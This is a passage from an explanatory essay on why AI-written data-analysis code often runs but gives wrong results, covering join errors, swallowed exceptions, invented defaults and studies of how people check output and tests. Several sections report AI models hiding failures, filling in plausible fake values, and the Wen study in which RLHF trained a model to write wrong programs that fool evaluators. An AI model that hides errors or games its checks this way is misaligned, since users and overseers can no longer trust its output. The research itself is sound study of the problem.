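In one task, the user wanted two top-five rankings side by side. The baseline agent merged the two tables without specifying how to match their rows, so the merge paired every row of the first with every row of the second and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of 5. This error is similar to the one in the join that turned the shop's $150 into $250. In another task, a join kept only the rows with a match in both tables, which dropped an entire year of data. Someone who knew that the answer should have five rows would reject the 25-row table immediately, but a missing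 year is much harder to see in a finished average.

The main tests used a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a better model would presumably solve more of the tasks. On one benchmark, though, switching DS-STAR to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna raised its score only from 0.484 to 0.530. Yan and colleagues built a competing system, so they have a stake in the comparison.

### The errors that still stop a program

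Models still write code that fails to compile or crashes. In *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), Nogueira, Vieira and Campos extended the PROBE data and analysed 86,726 errors that seven models made in C, C++, Java and Rust. In 52,669 cases the program failed to compile, and in 34,057 it stopped with an error during a test. They left out programs that ran but gave wrong outputs, so the study cannot be used to calculate s.

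Many of the errors were elementary. More than half of the C++ compilation errors came from using part of a standard library without first including it. In Java and Rust, the most common compilation error was using a value of the wrong type. The most common runtime error was trying to read an item outside the bounds of a list, such as the item at position −1.

GPT-oss:120b, the most recent model in the study, accounts for 102 of the C++ compilation errors, compared with 347 for GPT-4.1-mini and 2,486 for Qwen2.5:14b. It left out a required library only once.

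Whether an error stops the program can depend on the language. Most languages store ordinary whole numbers in a fixed amount of space. In Java, adding 1 to the largest such number, 2,147,483,647, overflows to −2,147,483,648, and the program keeps running. Rust stops with an error instead, at least in its development mode. Overflow accounted for 2,508 runtime errors in Rust, but 220 in Java, 145 in C and 62 in C++. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the difference to Rust's checks, which suggests that many programs in the other languages overflowed unnoticed.

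Languages also differ in how they handle unexpected input. When a file contains an unexpected blank line, the usual input functions in C and C++ skip it, and the program may read the wrong values. Java and Rust programs more often stop. Badly handled input caused about a quarter of runtime errors in Java and 22% in Rust, but 4% in C++ and 1% in C.

#### What happens after the AI sees the error message

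The models in the study could revise a failed program up to twice after receiving feedback such as the error message. The results are relevant to how many researchers in O'Brien's survey used AI for debugging.

When the original error had stopped a running program, 62% to 75% of the revised programs still crashed or failed to compile, depending on the kind of error. Another 20% to 34% ran but gave wrong output, and only 4% to 10% passed all their tests. So only about 10% to 28% of the revised programs that ran were right. Compilation errors were much easier to remove, and the revised programs passed all their tests somewhat more often, in 5% to 15% of cases depending on the error. Feedback removed a missing-library error in about 80% of cases, for example, but only about 15% of the programs repaired this way passed every test.

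These rates are probably worse than an ordinary user would see. The programs had already failed once, so they tended to come from problems that were hard for the models, and many that failed a test may have passed most of the others. Feedback looks more useful in PROBE, which counts individual tests across all the programs. Averaged over the five languages, feedback raised Qwen2.5:14b's share of right outputs from about 32% to 40%. But it also raised s from 0.45 to 0.54, because some programs that had failed visibly now ran and gave wrong outputs. The chance that a clean run's output was right therefore rose only from 52% to 55%.

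A clean run after a repair is also weaker evidence of correct code than a clean run on the first attempt, because the AI was trying to remove the error. The program gets revised until it stops crashing, and the user may then keep it even if it is wrong.

### Why wrong code tends to run

Almost all of a programming language's rules concern the form of a program rather than its purpose. Python will add up any column of numbers, so a program that sums order numbers instead of dollar amounts runs without errors. An AI that doesn't know which column the user means will usually choose one that exists and holds the right kind of data, so the program will run whether or not the guess was right.

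hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a guest article in *IEEE Spectrum* in which Jamie Twiss described a small test of such guesses. Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to repair a program that used a column missing from its table. No change to the code could supply the missing data, so the useful responses were to point out the problem or add a check for it. The older versions tended to do one or the other. Twiss argued that newer assistants were moving from obvious failures towards code that runs cleanly but is subtly wrong.

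In the formula, c is zero for this task because no correct program can produce the requested result. Any program that appears to produce it is wrong. The test illustrates well how a request to remove an error can lead to a silent one. It is poor evidence of how often that happens, since it used one deliberately impossible task and models that were available by early January 2026. It also does not establish Twiss's broader claim that coding assistants were getting worse, because a model could do badly on this task and still write correct code more often overall.

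#### Invented defaults

An AI can also keep a program running by supplying a value when the real one is missing. Suppose the shop starts taking orders in euros, and the AI adds code that looks up the exchange rate online:

```python
try:
    rate = get_rate("EUR", "USD")
except Exception:
    rate = 1.0
```

Python runs the line under `try`. If that line causes almost any error, Python runs the line under `except` and continues. When the exchange-rate service is unavailable, the program treats €50 as $50 and reports a revenue figure that is wrong but believable. Without the `try` and `except`, it would have stopped with an error message, and the owner would have known to run it again later.

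Replacing missing values with zero has a similar effect. If one of three orders has no recorded amount and the other two are for $100 and $50, pandas skips the missing amount and calculates an average of $75. If the AI's code replaces the missing amount with zero, the average falls to $50.

#### Suppressed errors

The `except` line above also suppresses an error, so nobody learns that the lookup failed. Parris (2026) gives a starker example in *AIRA*, where a function that tries to save data returns the status "ok" even if saving fails. It writes a warning to a log, but the rest of the program continues as though the data were safe. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes a similar problem that can mislead agents that repair software, where some commands return a success code even when they have changed nothing.

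Parris built a scanner to look for such patterns and compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 written by people. The scanner found 0.435 serious findings per AI file and 0.242 per human file, a ratio of 1.8. The rate was higher for AI files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript alike. An earlier pilot with 600 files found a ratio of 1.3, so the gap seems to depend a good deal on which files one compares.

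Parris proposes that the gap arises because training teaches models to avoid visible failure. AI companies train models partly on people's ratings of their output, and raters probably give a lower score to a program that crashes than to one that returns a slightly wrong answer. A model could then earn better ratings by hiding an error than by reporting it. This explanation is plausible, but comparing finished files cannot show what caused the difference between them.

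The scanner detects patterns, and some of them are harmless. For example, a shop's website should still show a product when it cannot load the recommendations. When Parris had an AI model look for the same problems, it reported about one for every 44 that the scanner reported. Parris takes this as a sign that the AI overlooks the kind of fault it makes itself, but it could also mean that the scanner flags a lot of acceptable code.

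Faults in error-handling code can survive for a long time because that code runs only when something else has gone wrong. Tests often miss it too. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 sets of changes that coding agents submitted to software projects. Error-handling code was the most consistently under-tested part. Tests failed to reach as much as 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python.

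### Making wrong code stop

A user can make a clean run more informative by making wrong programs more likely to stop with an error. Suppose the user is 80% confident in the code before running it. If a check cuts the share of wrong programs that run cleanly from 90% to 30%, a clean run raises that confidence to 93% instead of 82%, even though the AI writes correct code no more often than before. The pandas `validate` setting works this way. So does asking the AI to remove any `except` block that hides an error and any default value the user did not choose.

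Yan and colleagues built such checks into their data-analysis agent, RADAR. It requires the AI to state what each operation is meant to use, and compares this with what it has already observed in the data. If the AI tries to merge two tables of several rows without a rule for pairing their rows, RADAR rejects the operation and requires either a rule or confirmation that every combination is intended. This prevented the 25-row table, and the AI then matched the entries by rank.

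RADAR also checks filters. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", a filter for "United States" would match no rows. RADAR rejects the filter only if it has a complete list of the column's values, since a value missing from a short preview may appear further down. When a result is merely suspicious, such as a join that returns no rows, RADAR gives the AI more information and lets it decide.

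On the same 1,054 tasks, RADAR made 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for DS-STAR, and failed to deliver a result 24 times instead of 84. On one benchmark, it cost about a third as much as DS-STAR and took 89 seconds per task instead of 307, despite its extra checks. Silent errors rose to 377 with the checks and their feedback switched off, and to 409 when RADAR kept the checks but didn't examine the files' contents before starting the analysis.

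The checks worked best on faults that leave a trace in the data. Errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, while errors in selecting data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Selection errors are harder to catch because a program that analyses the wrong year is still performing a valid operation, and only someone who knows what the question meant can tell that the year is wrong.

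## Judging code by the look of its output

Checks built into a program catch only some silent errors, and the rest end up in the table, chart or number the user sees. The next easiest check is to look at that output, as many respondents to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues said they did. Looking can mean seeing only that the program produced something, judging that the output looks plausible, or comparing it with something the person already knows.

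Suppose the shop has grown to 2,000 orders worth $150,000. The join that once turned $150 into $250 now duplicates 40 orders averaging $75, so the program reports $153,000.

| Output | It exists | It looks plausible | Compared with something known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of orders | It has headings and rows | The first rows show real customers and ordinary prices | It has 2,040 rows for 2,000 orders |
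| Bar chart of monthly revenue | It has twelve labelled bars | December is the tallest | The bars add up to $3,000 more than customers paid |
| Single total | The program prints 153000 | That is about right for this shop | Customers paid $150,000 |

Only the last column reveals the fault. Checking that output exists rules out little more than an empty result. Judging plausibility can catch a large error, such as the original $250, but not an excess of 2%. Comparing row counts catches both. Duplicates are easy to spot in a table of three rows, where customer A appears twice, but someone who looks at the first few of 2,040 rows will probably see none.

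Output is hardest to judge by eye when it is a single number. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed marketing and sales staff one analysis in which the AI recommended a sales forecasting model because its mean squared error, about 133,936,095, was lower than another model's. Mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual sales. The AI did not give its square root, about 11,600, which is a typical size for a gap and which a manager could compare with ordinary sales. A chief marketing officer complained that there was no data to back it up and that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

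Recalculating a number from the same data can catch a reporting error but miss an error in the data. *MUSE*, a 2026 paper on a tool for supervising AI data analysis, includes a fictional sales manager who wonders about a model's accuracy score of 0.9296. The manager is reassured when the tool recomputes the score and gets the same figure. But if a join had duplicated half the rows, recomputing the score from those rows would give the same wrong figure.

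### How 22 analysts checked an AI's answers

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professionals with data analysis experience judge whether an AI had answered a question correctly. All worked at a large software company, in roles such as data scientist, software engineer and program manager. In the scenario, an intern had given an AI a dataset and a question and was unsure about the answer.

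The answers came from OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which writes and runs Python code. To find real errors, Gu and colleagues started with 660 questions written by data scientists, sampled 50 that GPT-4 had got wrong, and found 22 that Code Interpreter also got wrong. The final ten tasks had eight wrong answers and two right ones. Each participant had about 40 minutes for one to four tasks.

Participants could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and the table after each major step. They could sort and filter the tables but could not ask the AI questions. They also had a written description of what the analysis was for. A practice task with a deliberately chosen error made them alert to mistakes.

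In 41 of the 52 checks, participants began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. Once something looked wrong, they often turned to the data and asked whether it made sense. On 31 occasions, someone had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed an error. They then examined mainly the data in 17 of these cases, including 13 where they had switched from the procedure, and mainly the procedure in the other 14.

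Participants usually noticed mismatches with something they knew or had just seen. One objected that "Jurassic World is not a Bollywood movie". Another was checking the AI's list of the five top-rated Nivea products. The list included products rated below 5, even though the original data contained more than five products rated 5. The AI had overlooked products listed under a separate brand, Nivea Men.

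#### Which errors participants missed

Gu and colleagues give no overall miss rate, but they list the steps of every check. Based on those lists, the table shows how many participants noticed a possible problem with each wrong answer.

| What the AI did wrong | Noticed a possible problem |
|---|---|
| Left out Nivea Men products | 4 of 4 |
| Cleaned up one column but ignored correct data in others | 4 of 4 |
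| Misread what a column of hotel data meant | 5 of 6 |
| Failed to deal with bad budget figures for films | 4 of 5 |
| Counted bookings instead of flights, and filtered in the wrong order | 4 of 5 |
| Found the lowest single fare instead of the lowest average fare | 3 of 6 |
| Counted units returned instead of different products returned | 2 of 4 |
| Calculated percentages in the wrong direction | 2 of 5 |

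These numbers only approximate detection rates, because the problem a participant noticed may not have been the real one, and one participant ran out of time without noticing anything. Still, they suggest that faults in the data itself, such as a missing brand, attract more attention. The last three errors produced valid figures that answered a slightly different question, so nothing in the data looked odd.

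Participants also noticed a possible problem in 6 of the 13 checks of correct answers. One did quick mental arithmetic and thought a merged table had the wrong number of rows. Participants noticed nothing in 28% of the checks of wrong answers and 54% of the checks of correct ones. If those rates held generally, noticing nothing would roughly halve the odds of an error, which is useful but far from proof that the answer is correct. The sample is too small for a precise figure.

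In the flights task that Gu and colleagues describe, the data had a row for each booking, so the AI's count of flights was too high for much the same reason as the shop's revenue. One participant thought that "2800 flights felt like a lot" for a day and investigated. Another also doubted the result at first, but compared it with the AI's explanation and code and decided it "looked more or less correct".

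The other miss concerned returned products. The participant did work out what answer to expect, but used the AI's explanation and code. The expected answer therefore contained the AI's mistake and matched the code's answer, so comparing the two could not reveal the error.

### Why the same habit helps some people and misleads others

In *GridBook*, Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues tested an earlier tool, a spreadsheet that turns requests typed in ordinary English into formulas. The 20 data analysts who tried it could see both the formula and its result, but they relied heavily on eyeballing the result instead of reading the formula or testing it thoroughly. O'Brien and colleagues cite this study and Gu's as conflicting evidence on checking by eye, which they describe as successful in Gu's study and as leading to overconfidence in wrong results in *GridBook*.

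Both groups were data analysts, so expertise alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Their situations differed more. Gu's participants only had to decide whether an answer was right, and they could follow the data through each step. The GridBook users were trying to get an analysis done and looked mainly at the final result, which is usually a number whether the formula is right or wrong. The findings also conflict less than they first appear to, because Gu's participants often noticed nothing wrong.

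#### Overconfidence in spreadsheets

People were overconfident about spreadsheets long before AI could write formulas. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) cites a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould in which nine highly experienced users each built three spreadsheets. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% had errors, and every user made at least one. On average, the users had rated themselves "quite confident", or 4 out of 5.

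Panko asked 80 students who had taken a spreadsheet course to build a two-year income statement and then estimate the probability that they had made an error. Those working alone estimated 18% on average, but 86% of them had made an error. Groups of three made errors in only 27% of their spreadsheets, though they were also overconfident, estimating 13%.

The task shows that a wrong result can look as plausible as the correct one. The factory rent was $3,000 a month, and with everything entered correctly, the first year's profit after tax is $104,250. If someone enters $3,000 as the rent for the whole year, the profit comes to $129,000.

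Panko attributes the overconfidence partly to a lack of feedback. Expert bridge players analyse the outcome of every hand and judge their chances well. Blackjack dealers see many hands but don't need to analyse them, and they judge the odds no better than anyone else. People who make spreadsheets rarely test them afterwards, so they seldom learn how many errors they leave behind. Catching a few mistakes as they work may even make them more confident, because they conclude that they are good at it.

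Someone who accepts AI-generated code because its output looks right gets equally little feedback, since they may never discover a silent error. The spreadsheet experiments were about people's own work, though, and some people may be more suspicious of an AI's work.

#### Warnings are not enough

Panko also tried telling students how many others had got the same task wrong, but this reduced overconfidence and errors only modestly. Virk and Liu asked ten marketing and sales professionals, none of whom had worked as a programmer or data scientist, to find flaws in eight AI analyses of sales data for a fictional television company. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI often made mistakes. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 base pay.

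The AI, an older model called Llama 3.1, had revised its code until it ran without errors. The ten participants saw a written account of the method and results but no code. They did not consistently catch any of the flaws, and all ten missed some serious ones. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five participants noticed. In another, it explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays. Most participants missed this, although seasonal demand is basic knowledge in marketing.

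Participants were better at spotting mistakes in the text than omissions. When Virk and Liu split new analyses into separate steps for a second group, eight of nine participants noticed that the AI had tested only one price. When the researchers also listed two alternatives for each step, only four of nine noticed. Some participants found the alternatives too technical. But the effect was inconsistent, since participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks.

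These participants were wary and knew their field, but many did not apply what they knew. It might have helped to write down a few expectations before reading the answer, such as that sales should peak before Christmas. Gu and colleagues likewise advise analysts to state their expectations and compare the output with them.

Software can also flag parts of an analysis that need attention. In an experiment in *MUSE* (2026), 15 people supervised AI agents building prediction models. Participants who saw only the agents' raw logs succeeded in 5 of 10 tasks. Two other groups, which used different interfaces with summaries and automatic warnings, each succeeded in 9 of 10. All seven failed attempts reached the 30-minute limit, so the participants may have run out of time rather than accepted a wrong result.

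Of the warnings, 56% were about the agent's unverified assumptions about the data's columns, and another 16% were about missing data it had not inspected. Yet users of the MUSE interface requested only two revisions in response to warnings about what the data meant, compared with seven after warnings about methods, such as evaluating a model on a single split of the data. Problems with methods often have a standard fix, whereas only someone who knows the data can say what a column means.

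### What the eye can judge in a chart

People seem especially ready to accept charts on sight. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, one researcher called a figure "literally visually validated", and another respondent said of AI-generated plots, "I probably accept it immediately."

A user can reasonably judge a chart's formatting by looking at it, since the picture contains everything needed to judge it. But the heights of the bars depend on how the program filtered, joined and averaged the data, which the picture doesn't show.

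With the shop's original two orders, the duplicated row makes a bar chart of total revenue per customer show A at $200 instead of $100. An owner who remembers the order might notice. A bar chart of the average order per customer still looks right, because the average of $100 and $100 is $100. A scatter plot with one dot per order may also look right, because the two copies of A's order land on the same spot. A missing month can be just as hard to see, since a line chart may connect February to April.

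Some respondents used a chart as a starting point for further checks. One compared the points with the original data and considered whether the trend made sense. Another got slightly different results than expected and looked up the plotting function's settings. O'Brien and her co-authors suggest that AI tools should provide extra views showing what happened to the data before plotting. Users can get some of this information by asking for the table behind the chart, with the number of rows that went into each bar.

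It also helps to know who or what made the chart. Gu and colleagues gave participants automatic summaries with a small chart for every column. Many participants liked the summaries, but three distrusted them because they couldn't tell how the software had produced them. An ordinary charting tool draws the same chart from the same table every time, so it can give a fairly dependable view of the original data. But if the AI has already altered the table, the chart will include any mistakes the AI made.

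### Properties worth checking

A few properties are quick to check in almost any table, including the one behind a chart or a total:

- Row counts: how many rows went in, how many came out, and should the two be equal?
- Totals: does the sum match the sum before the operation, or an outside record such as bank deposits?
- Ranges: are the smallest and largest values possible, are they in the right unit, and do the dates cover the whole period?
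- Missing values: how many are there, and did the program drop them or fill them in?
- Symmetry: do values that should mirror each other do so, such as the distances from Leeds to York and from York to Leeds?

Each check requires some idea of the right answer. One participant in Gu's study wanted to see whether the percentages in a column added up to 100, which would have made them confident "just at a glance". The AI's percentages added up to 100 across the languages within each genre of show, but they should have added up across the genres within each language. Checking the total catches this error only if the person knows which percentages should add up to 100.

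Gu and colleagues recommend using several kinds of check, because a reasonable-looking pattern can hide a problem. For the shop's join, three lines are enough:

```python
print(len(orders), len(report))
print(orders["amount"].sum(), report["amount"].sum())
print(orders["customer"].nunique(), report["customer"].nunique())
```

They print the number of rows, the total and the number of distinct customers before and after the join. The table also shows ranges and missing values, and the results of the same checks when customer C has a $100 order but no address.

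| Property | Two orders: before and after | With customer C: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 2 and **3** | 3 and 3 |
| Total | $150 and **$250** | $250 and $250 |
| Smallest and largest amounts | $50–$100 and $50–$100 | $50–$100 and $50–$100 |
| Missing values | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Different customers | 2 and 2 | 3 and **2** |

With two orders, the duplicate shows up in both the row count and the total. With customer C included, A's duplicate and C's missing order cancel out in both figures, and only the number of different customers shows a problem. Comparing totals customer by customer would show both faults, since A's revenue doubles and C's disappears.

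## Trying a few inputs by hand

A user can also invent an input whose right answer is easy to work out, run the program on it and compare the output with that answer. One respondent in O'Brien's survey did this with two small files of mock data. The shop owner could make up three orders and add them up by hand. The hand-calculated answer serves as a test oracle, and it takes little effort to produce because the user chooses small inputs.

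How much a few tests can show depends on how often the fault appears. Suppose a program gives a wrong result on a fraction q of the inputs it will meet in use, and the user draws test inputs at random from that same population. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, so that the choice of one input has no influence on the next, the chance that all k of them miss it is

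P(k tests miss the fault) = (1 − q)^k

| Share of inputs with a wrong result (q) | 1 test misses it | 3 tests miss it | 10 tests miss it | 34 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 3% |
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 71% |

Three tests will therefore usually catch a fault that spoils half of all results but miss one that spoils a tenth. The formula also gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every test passes. After three random tests, a user can be 95% confident only that the program fails on less than 63% of inputs. The limit falls to about 8% after 34 tests and to 1% after about 300.

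The Bayes calculation for a clean run also works for a set of tests, with s as the share of wrong programs that pass them all. If a user starts 80% confident that the program is correct, and every wrong program fails on a tenth of its inputs, three passed tests raise that confidence to 85% and 34 raise it to 99%.

Some faults appear on far more inputs than others, so the first few tests catch the most. If half of 100 wrong programs fail on 50% of inputs and the other half on 1%, three random tests catch about 45 of them, nearly all from the first group. Three more tests catch only about 7. A quick try is therefore worthwhile, but the wrong programs that pass it mostly have rare faults.

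The size of each input matters too. If one customer in ten has two addresses, a trial table with a single order has a 10% chance of revealing the fault in the shop's revenue program, while a table with ten orders from different customers has a 65% chance. The owner can still quickly add up ten amounts by hand to find the right total, but adding up 2,000 would take too long.

### People choose inputs on which the program works

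The formula overestimates real users' chances of finding a fault because they don't choose inputs at random. They tend to pick simple ones, and some faults never appear on those. For such faults, q is zero in the tests, however large it is in use, so more tests of the same kind won't help. For example, every trial table with one address per customer gives the right revenue.

Bijlsma, Doorn and colleagues (2021), in *How do students test software units?*, asked 31 first-year computing students which inputs they would use to test some short functions. One function should return the position of the lowest number in a list, counting from 0. Here it is in Python instead of the original Java:

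```python
def lowest_position(numbers):
    best = 1
    for i in range(1, len(numbers)):
        if numbers[i] < numbers[best]:
            best = i
    return best
```

Both the starting guess and the search begin at position 1, so the function never considers the first number.

| Input | Right answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 0, 2, −1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | **1** |
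| 7 | 0 | **1** |

The first input in the table, which came from a student, has negative and repeated numbers and looks fairly thorough, but the function gets it right because the lowest number is at the end. In a random list of n different numbers, the lowest comes first with probability 1/n. Three random lists of six numbers would miss the fault 58% of the time, and three lists of 100 numbers would miss it 97% of the time. Short lists make better tests here, whereas the revenue program needed long tables. A list with a single number reveals the fault every time, though it may seem too trivial to try.

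Another function is meant to find the longest run of days below freezing. Its counter starts at −1 instead of 0, so it undercounts a frost that begins on the first day. As printed, it also ignores any frost that lasts until the final day. For temperatures of 5, −1, −2 and 3 it correctly returns 2. For −1, −1, 0 and 1 it returns 1, and for 5, −1 and −2 it returns 0, though the right answer is 2 in both cases. Someone making up a test by hand may well put a mild day on either side of the cold spell and so miss both faults.

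Programmers call tests like these "happy path" tests, because they assume ideal input. Bijlsma and colleagues found 33 sets of answers that contained only these tests, and only nine that they could interpret as testing boundaries, such as an empty list. The students had no training in testing, yet only 24% agreed that several correct runs would show that a program they had written worked well.

Bijlsma and colleagues also cite a study in which Edwards examined tests that students submitted with a programming assignment. The tests exercised 95.4% of the alternative paths through the code but detected only 13.6% of the bugs in the class's programs. Most of the students wrote much the same tests, so a friend's tests may miss the same bugs as one's own.

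Training and experience do not remove the habit of favoring tests meant to show that a program works. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005) reports that testers run about four times as many of these tests as tests that challenge the program. Expertise and a complete description of what the program should do may reduce the bias, but skilled computer scientists still showed it. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports the same preference in two experiments with people of varying expertise.

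At a ratio of four confirming tests to one challenging test, a person who runs five tests challenges the program once. If a fault never appears on confirming inputs and appears on half of the challenging ones, those five tests miss it 50% of the time, compared with 3% for five challenging tests. Confirming tests are still the quickest way to reject a program that does not work at all.

Even thorough hand-written tests can miss errors. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) measured how well AI models write post-conditions, which are exact statements of what must be true of a program's result. Of Claude 3.7's post-conditions that passed the paper's hand-written tests, 9.6% failed once automatically generated tests were added.

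 The hand-written tests had exercised every branch of the code.

Writing more tests does not necessarily help either. In a student experiment reported in *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), participants with a general AI assistant submitted an average of 28.3 tests for one exercise, while those who wrote their own tests with a tool's recommendations submitted 12.0. The larger sets did not find significantly more faults. If the tests were independent and each had a 10% chance of exposing a fault (q = 0.1), going from 12 tests to 28 would cut the chance of missing it from 28% to 5%. The extra tests may have resembled the earlier ones, or the experiment, which was small, may have failed to detect a real difference.

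#### Faults that need two steps to appear

For an app with buttons and forms, an input is a sequence of actions, and trying each feature once covers very few of the possible sequences. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app-building service Lovable each make four web apps, then add to and change them. It found 23 distinct failures in apps that appeared to work, including at least one in every system's apps.

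In DeepSeek's shopping app, a promotional code failed when the cart contained limited-edition items. A user who tried the code on an ordinary item would have seen it work. All three systems made an image gallery that saved favourites by their position instead of by the image. Marking a favourite worked, but after the user reloaded the page, the saved favourites referred to different images. In another app, a user could make task B depend on task A, but then making task C depend on A silently rearranged all three.

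### An experiment with ten evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how often people accept wrong programs after trying their own inputs.

The problems came from APPS, a benchmark of difficult programming puzzles with an average of 34 tests each. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests. The evaluators were ten university students, mainly in computer science and electronic engineering, with experience in Python. The researchers had hired 20 and dropped those who cheated or were careless in a training round.

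Each evaluator saw a problem and an AI-written Python program and had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. They could write their own test inputs and run the code, but could not copy it into a chatbot. They rated their confidence that the program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as accepting it. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong.

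In a pilot study, the evaluators often relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Even if the tests had been random, two of them would miss a fault that each had a 10% chance of exposing (q = 0.1) about 81% of the time.

#### Training a model to pass simple tests

Wen and colleagues studied what happens when developers train a model on judgements like these. A common way to do so is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict the ratings. They then repeatedly adjust the first model so that its outputs receive higher predicted ratings. The first model learns to produce what raters approve of, which may not be correct.

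The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a second model, so they used a stand-in based on the pilot. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were the ones that the most programs from the original model passed.

This reward, based on whether a program passed two easy tests, matched human judgement surprisingly well. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The verdicts correlated less strongly, at 0.49, with whether the program was actually correct.

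The researchers first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model, to imitate correct solutions. The evaluators then judged programs from before and after the reward training without knowing which was which.

| | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| All verdicts that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

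The first row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after the training, so it compares programs for the same problems. Overall, acceptance rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so a lack of effort does not explain their extra mistakes. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors on the later programs, but with so few people, the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

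Wen and colleagues also trained a model that was rewarded only when its programs passed every test. Its programs were correct more often, and false acceptance rose much less. The choice of tests used for the reward seems to have mattered a lot. Users can create pressure similar to that of a reward based on easy tests if they keep asking an AI to revise a program until it passes the same two easy inputs.

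### How the wrong programs got accepted

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations and proposed three reasons for the increase. The most direct is that the trained model wrote wrong programs that passed the tests people tend to write. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the evaluator's first test, whereas those from the trained model could pass all three to five tests.

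In one case, a program passed four tests and the evaluator was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. A program with that pass rate would pass four tests drawn at random from the benchmark about once in 200 tries. The researchers chose this case because it was striking, but it shows how far a person's tests can be from a random sample.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job). Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to depend on their tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the original model's passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The evaluator rejected the original model's program because its clear structure made a missing condition easy to see, while the trained model's program passed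 all three of the evaluator's tests.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program looked at the previous two customers' banknotes without checking that there had been two customers, and the evaluator spotted this easily. The trained model's program included such a check and passed five tests, but it was still wrong.

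### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found problems with the training. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading output, but they doubt whether this experiment shows it happening under ordinary conditions, as Wen and colleagues had argued.

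In the programming experiment, the training software cut off any prompt longer than 384 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chandna and colleagues estimate that roughly 30% to 35% of prompts lost text this way. A model that is given only part of a problem is unlikely to learn to solve it, but it may still learn what tends to pass two easy tests.

The software also limited the model's answers to 384 tokens. A longer program would be cut off and probably fail, so the limit may have encouraged dense code. This could explain the poor readability even if the model was not seeking approval. Chandna and colleagues conclude that the setup probably inflated the reported effects significantly.

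Chandna and colleagues tested this idea only on the other half of Wen's study, in which models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. The stories had been cut far more severely, and 86% to 88% of the shortened versions lacked the information needed to answer the question. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

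When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the cuts alone may not explain the original result. They did not repeat the programming training or either human study. Wen's team told them it had deliberately limited the information because real evaluators also work with limits.

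The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes wrong code this much more convincing. It weakens less the narrower finding that the evaluators accepted more wrong programs from a model rewarded for passing two simple tests. That reward plausibly explains the increase, but the size of the increase, 18 points, is an unreliable guide to other models.

Before the model's reward training, experienced students who were paid for correct verdicts and had nine minutes per program accepted about three in ten wrong programs. This figure does not depend on the disputed step. Chandna and colleagues also measured the original programming model's accuracy at 35%, similar to the figure in Wen's paper.

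An ordinary user might do better or worse. Contest problems are probably harder to judge than a report on a shop's revenue, but few users spend nine minutes looking for faults in a short program. If the evaluators had accepted every correct program, their approval would have raised a program's chance of being correct from 50% to about 77%. They probably rejected some correct programs, which would make the second figure lower.

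### Newer evidence on what people accept

DeepSeek-Coder-7B is far weaker than the models people use now, which get more of the easy inputs right. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) compared standard Linux tools with versions written by a coding agent, using fuzz testing, which feeds a program large amounts of automatically generated input. The agent's versions were typically as reliable as the latest human-written ones, and often more so. But fuzz testing mainly detects crashes and freezes, so it is a poor test for plausible wrong answers.

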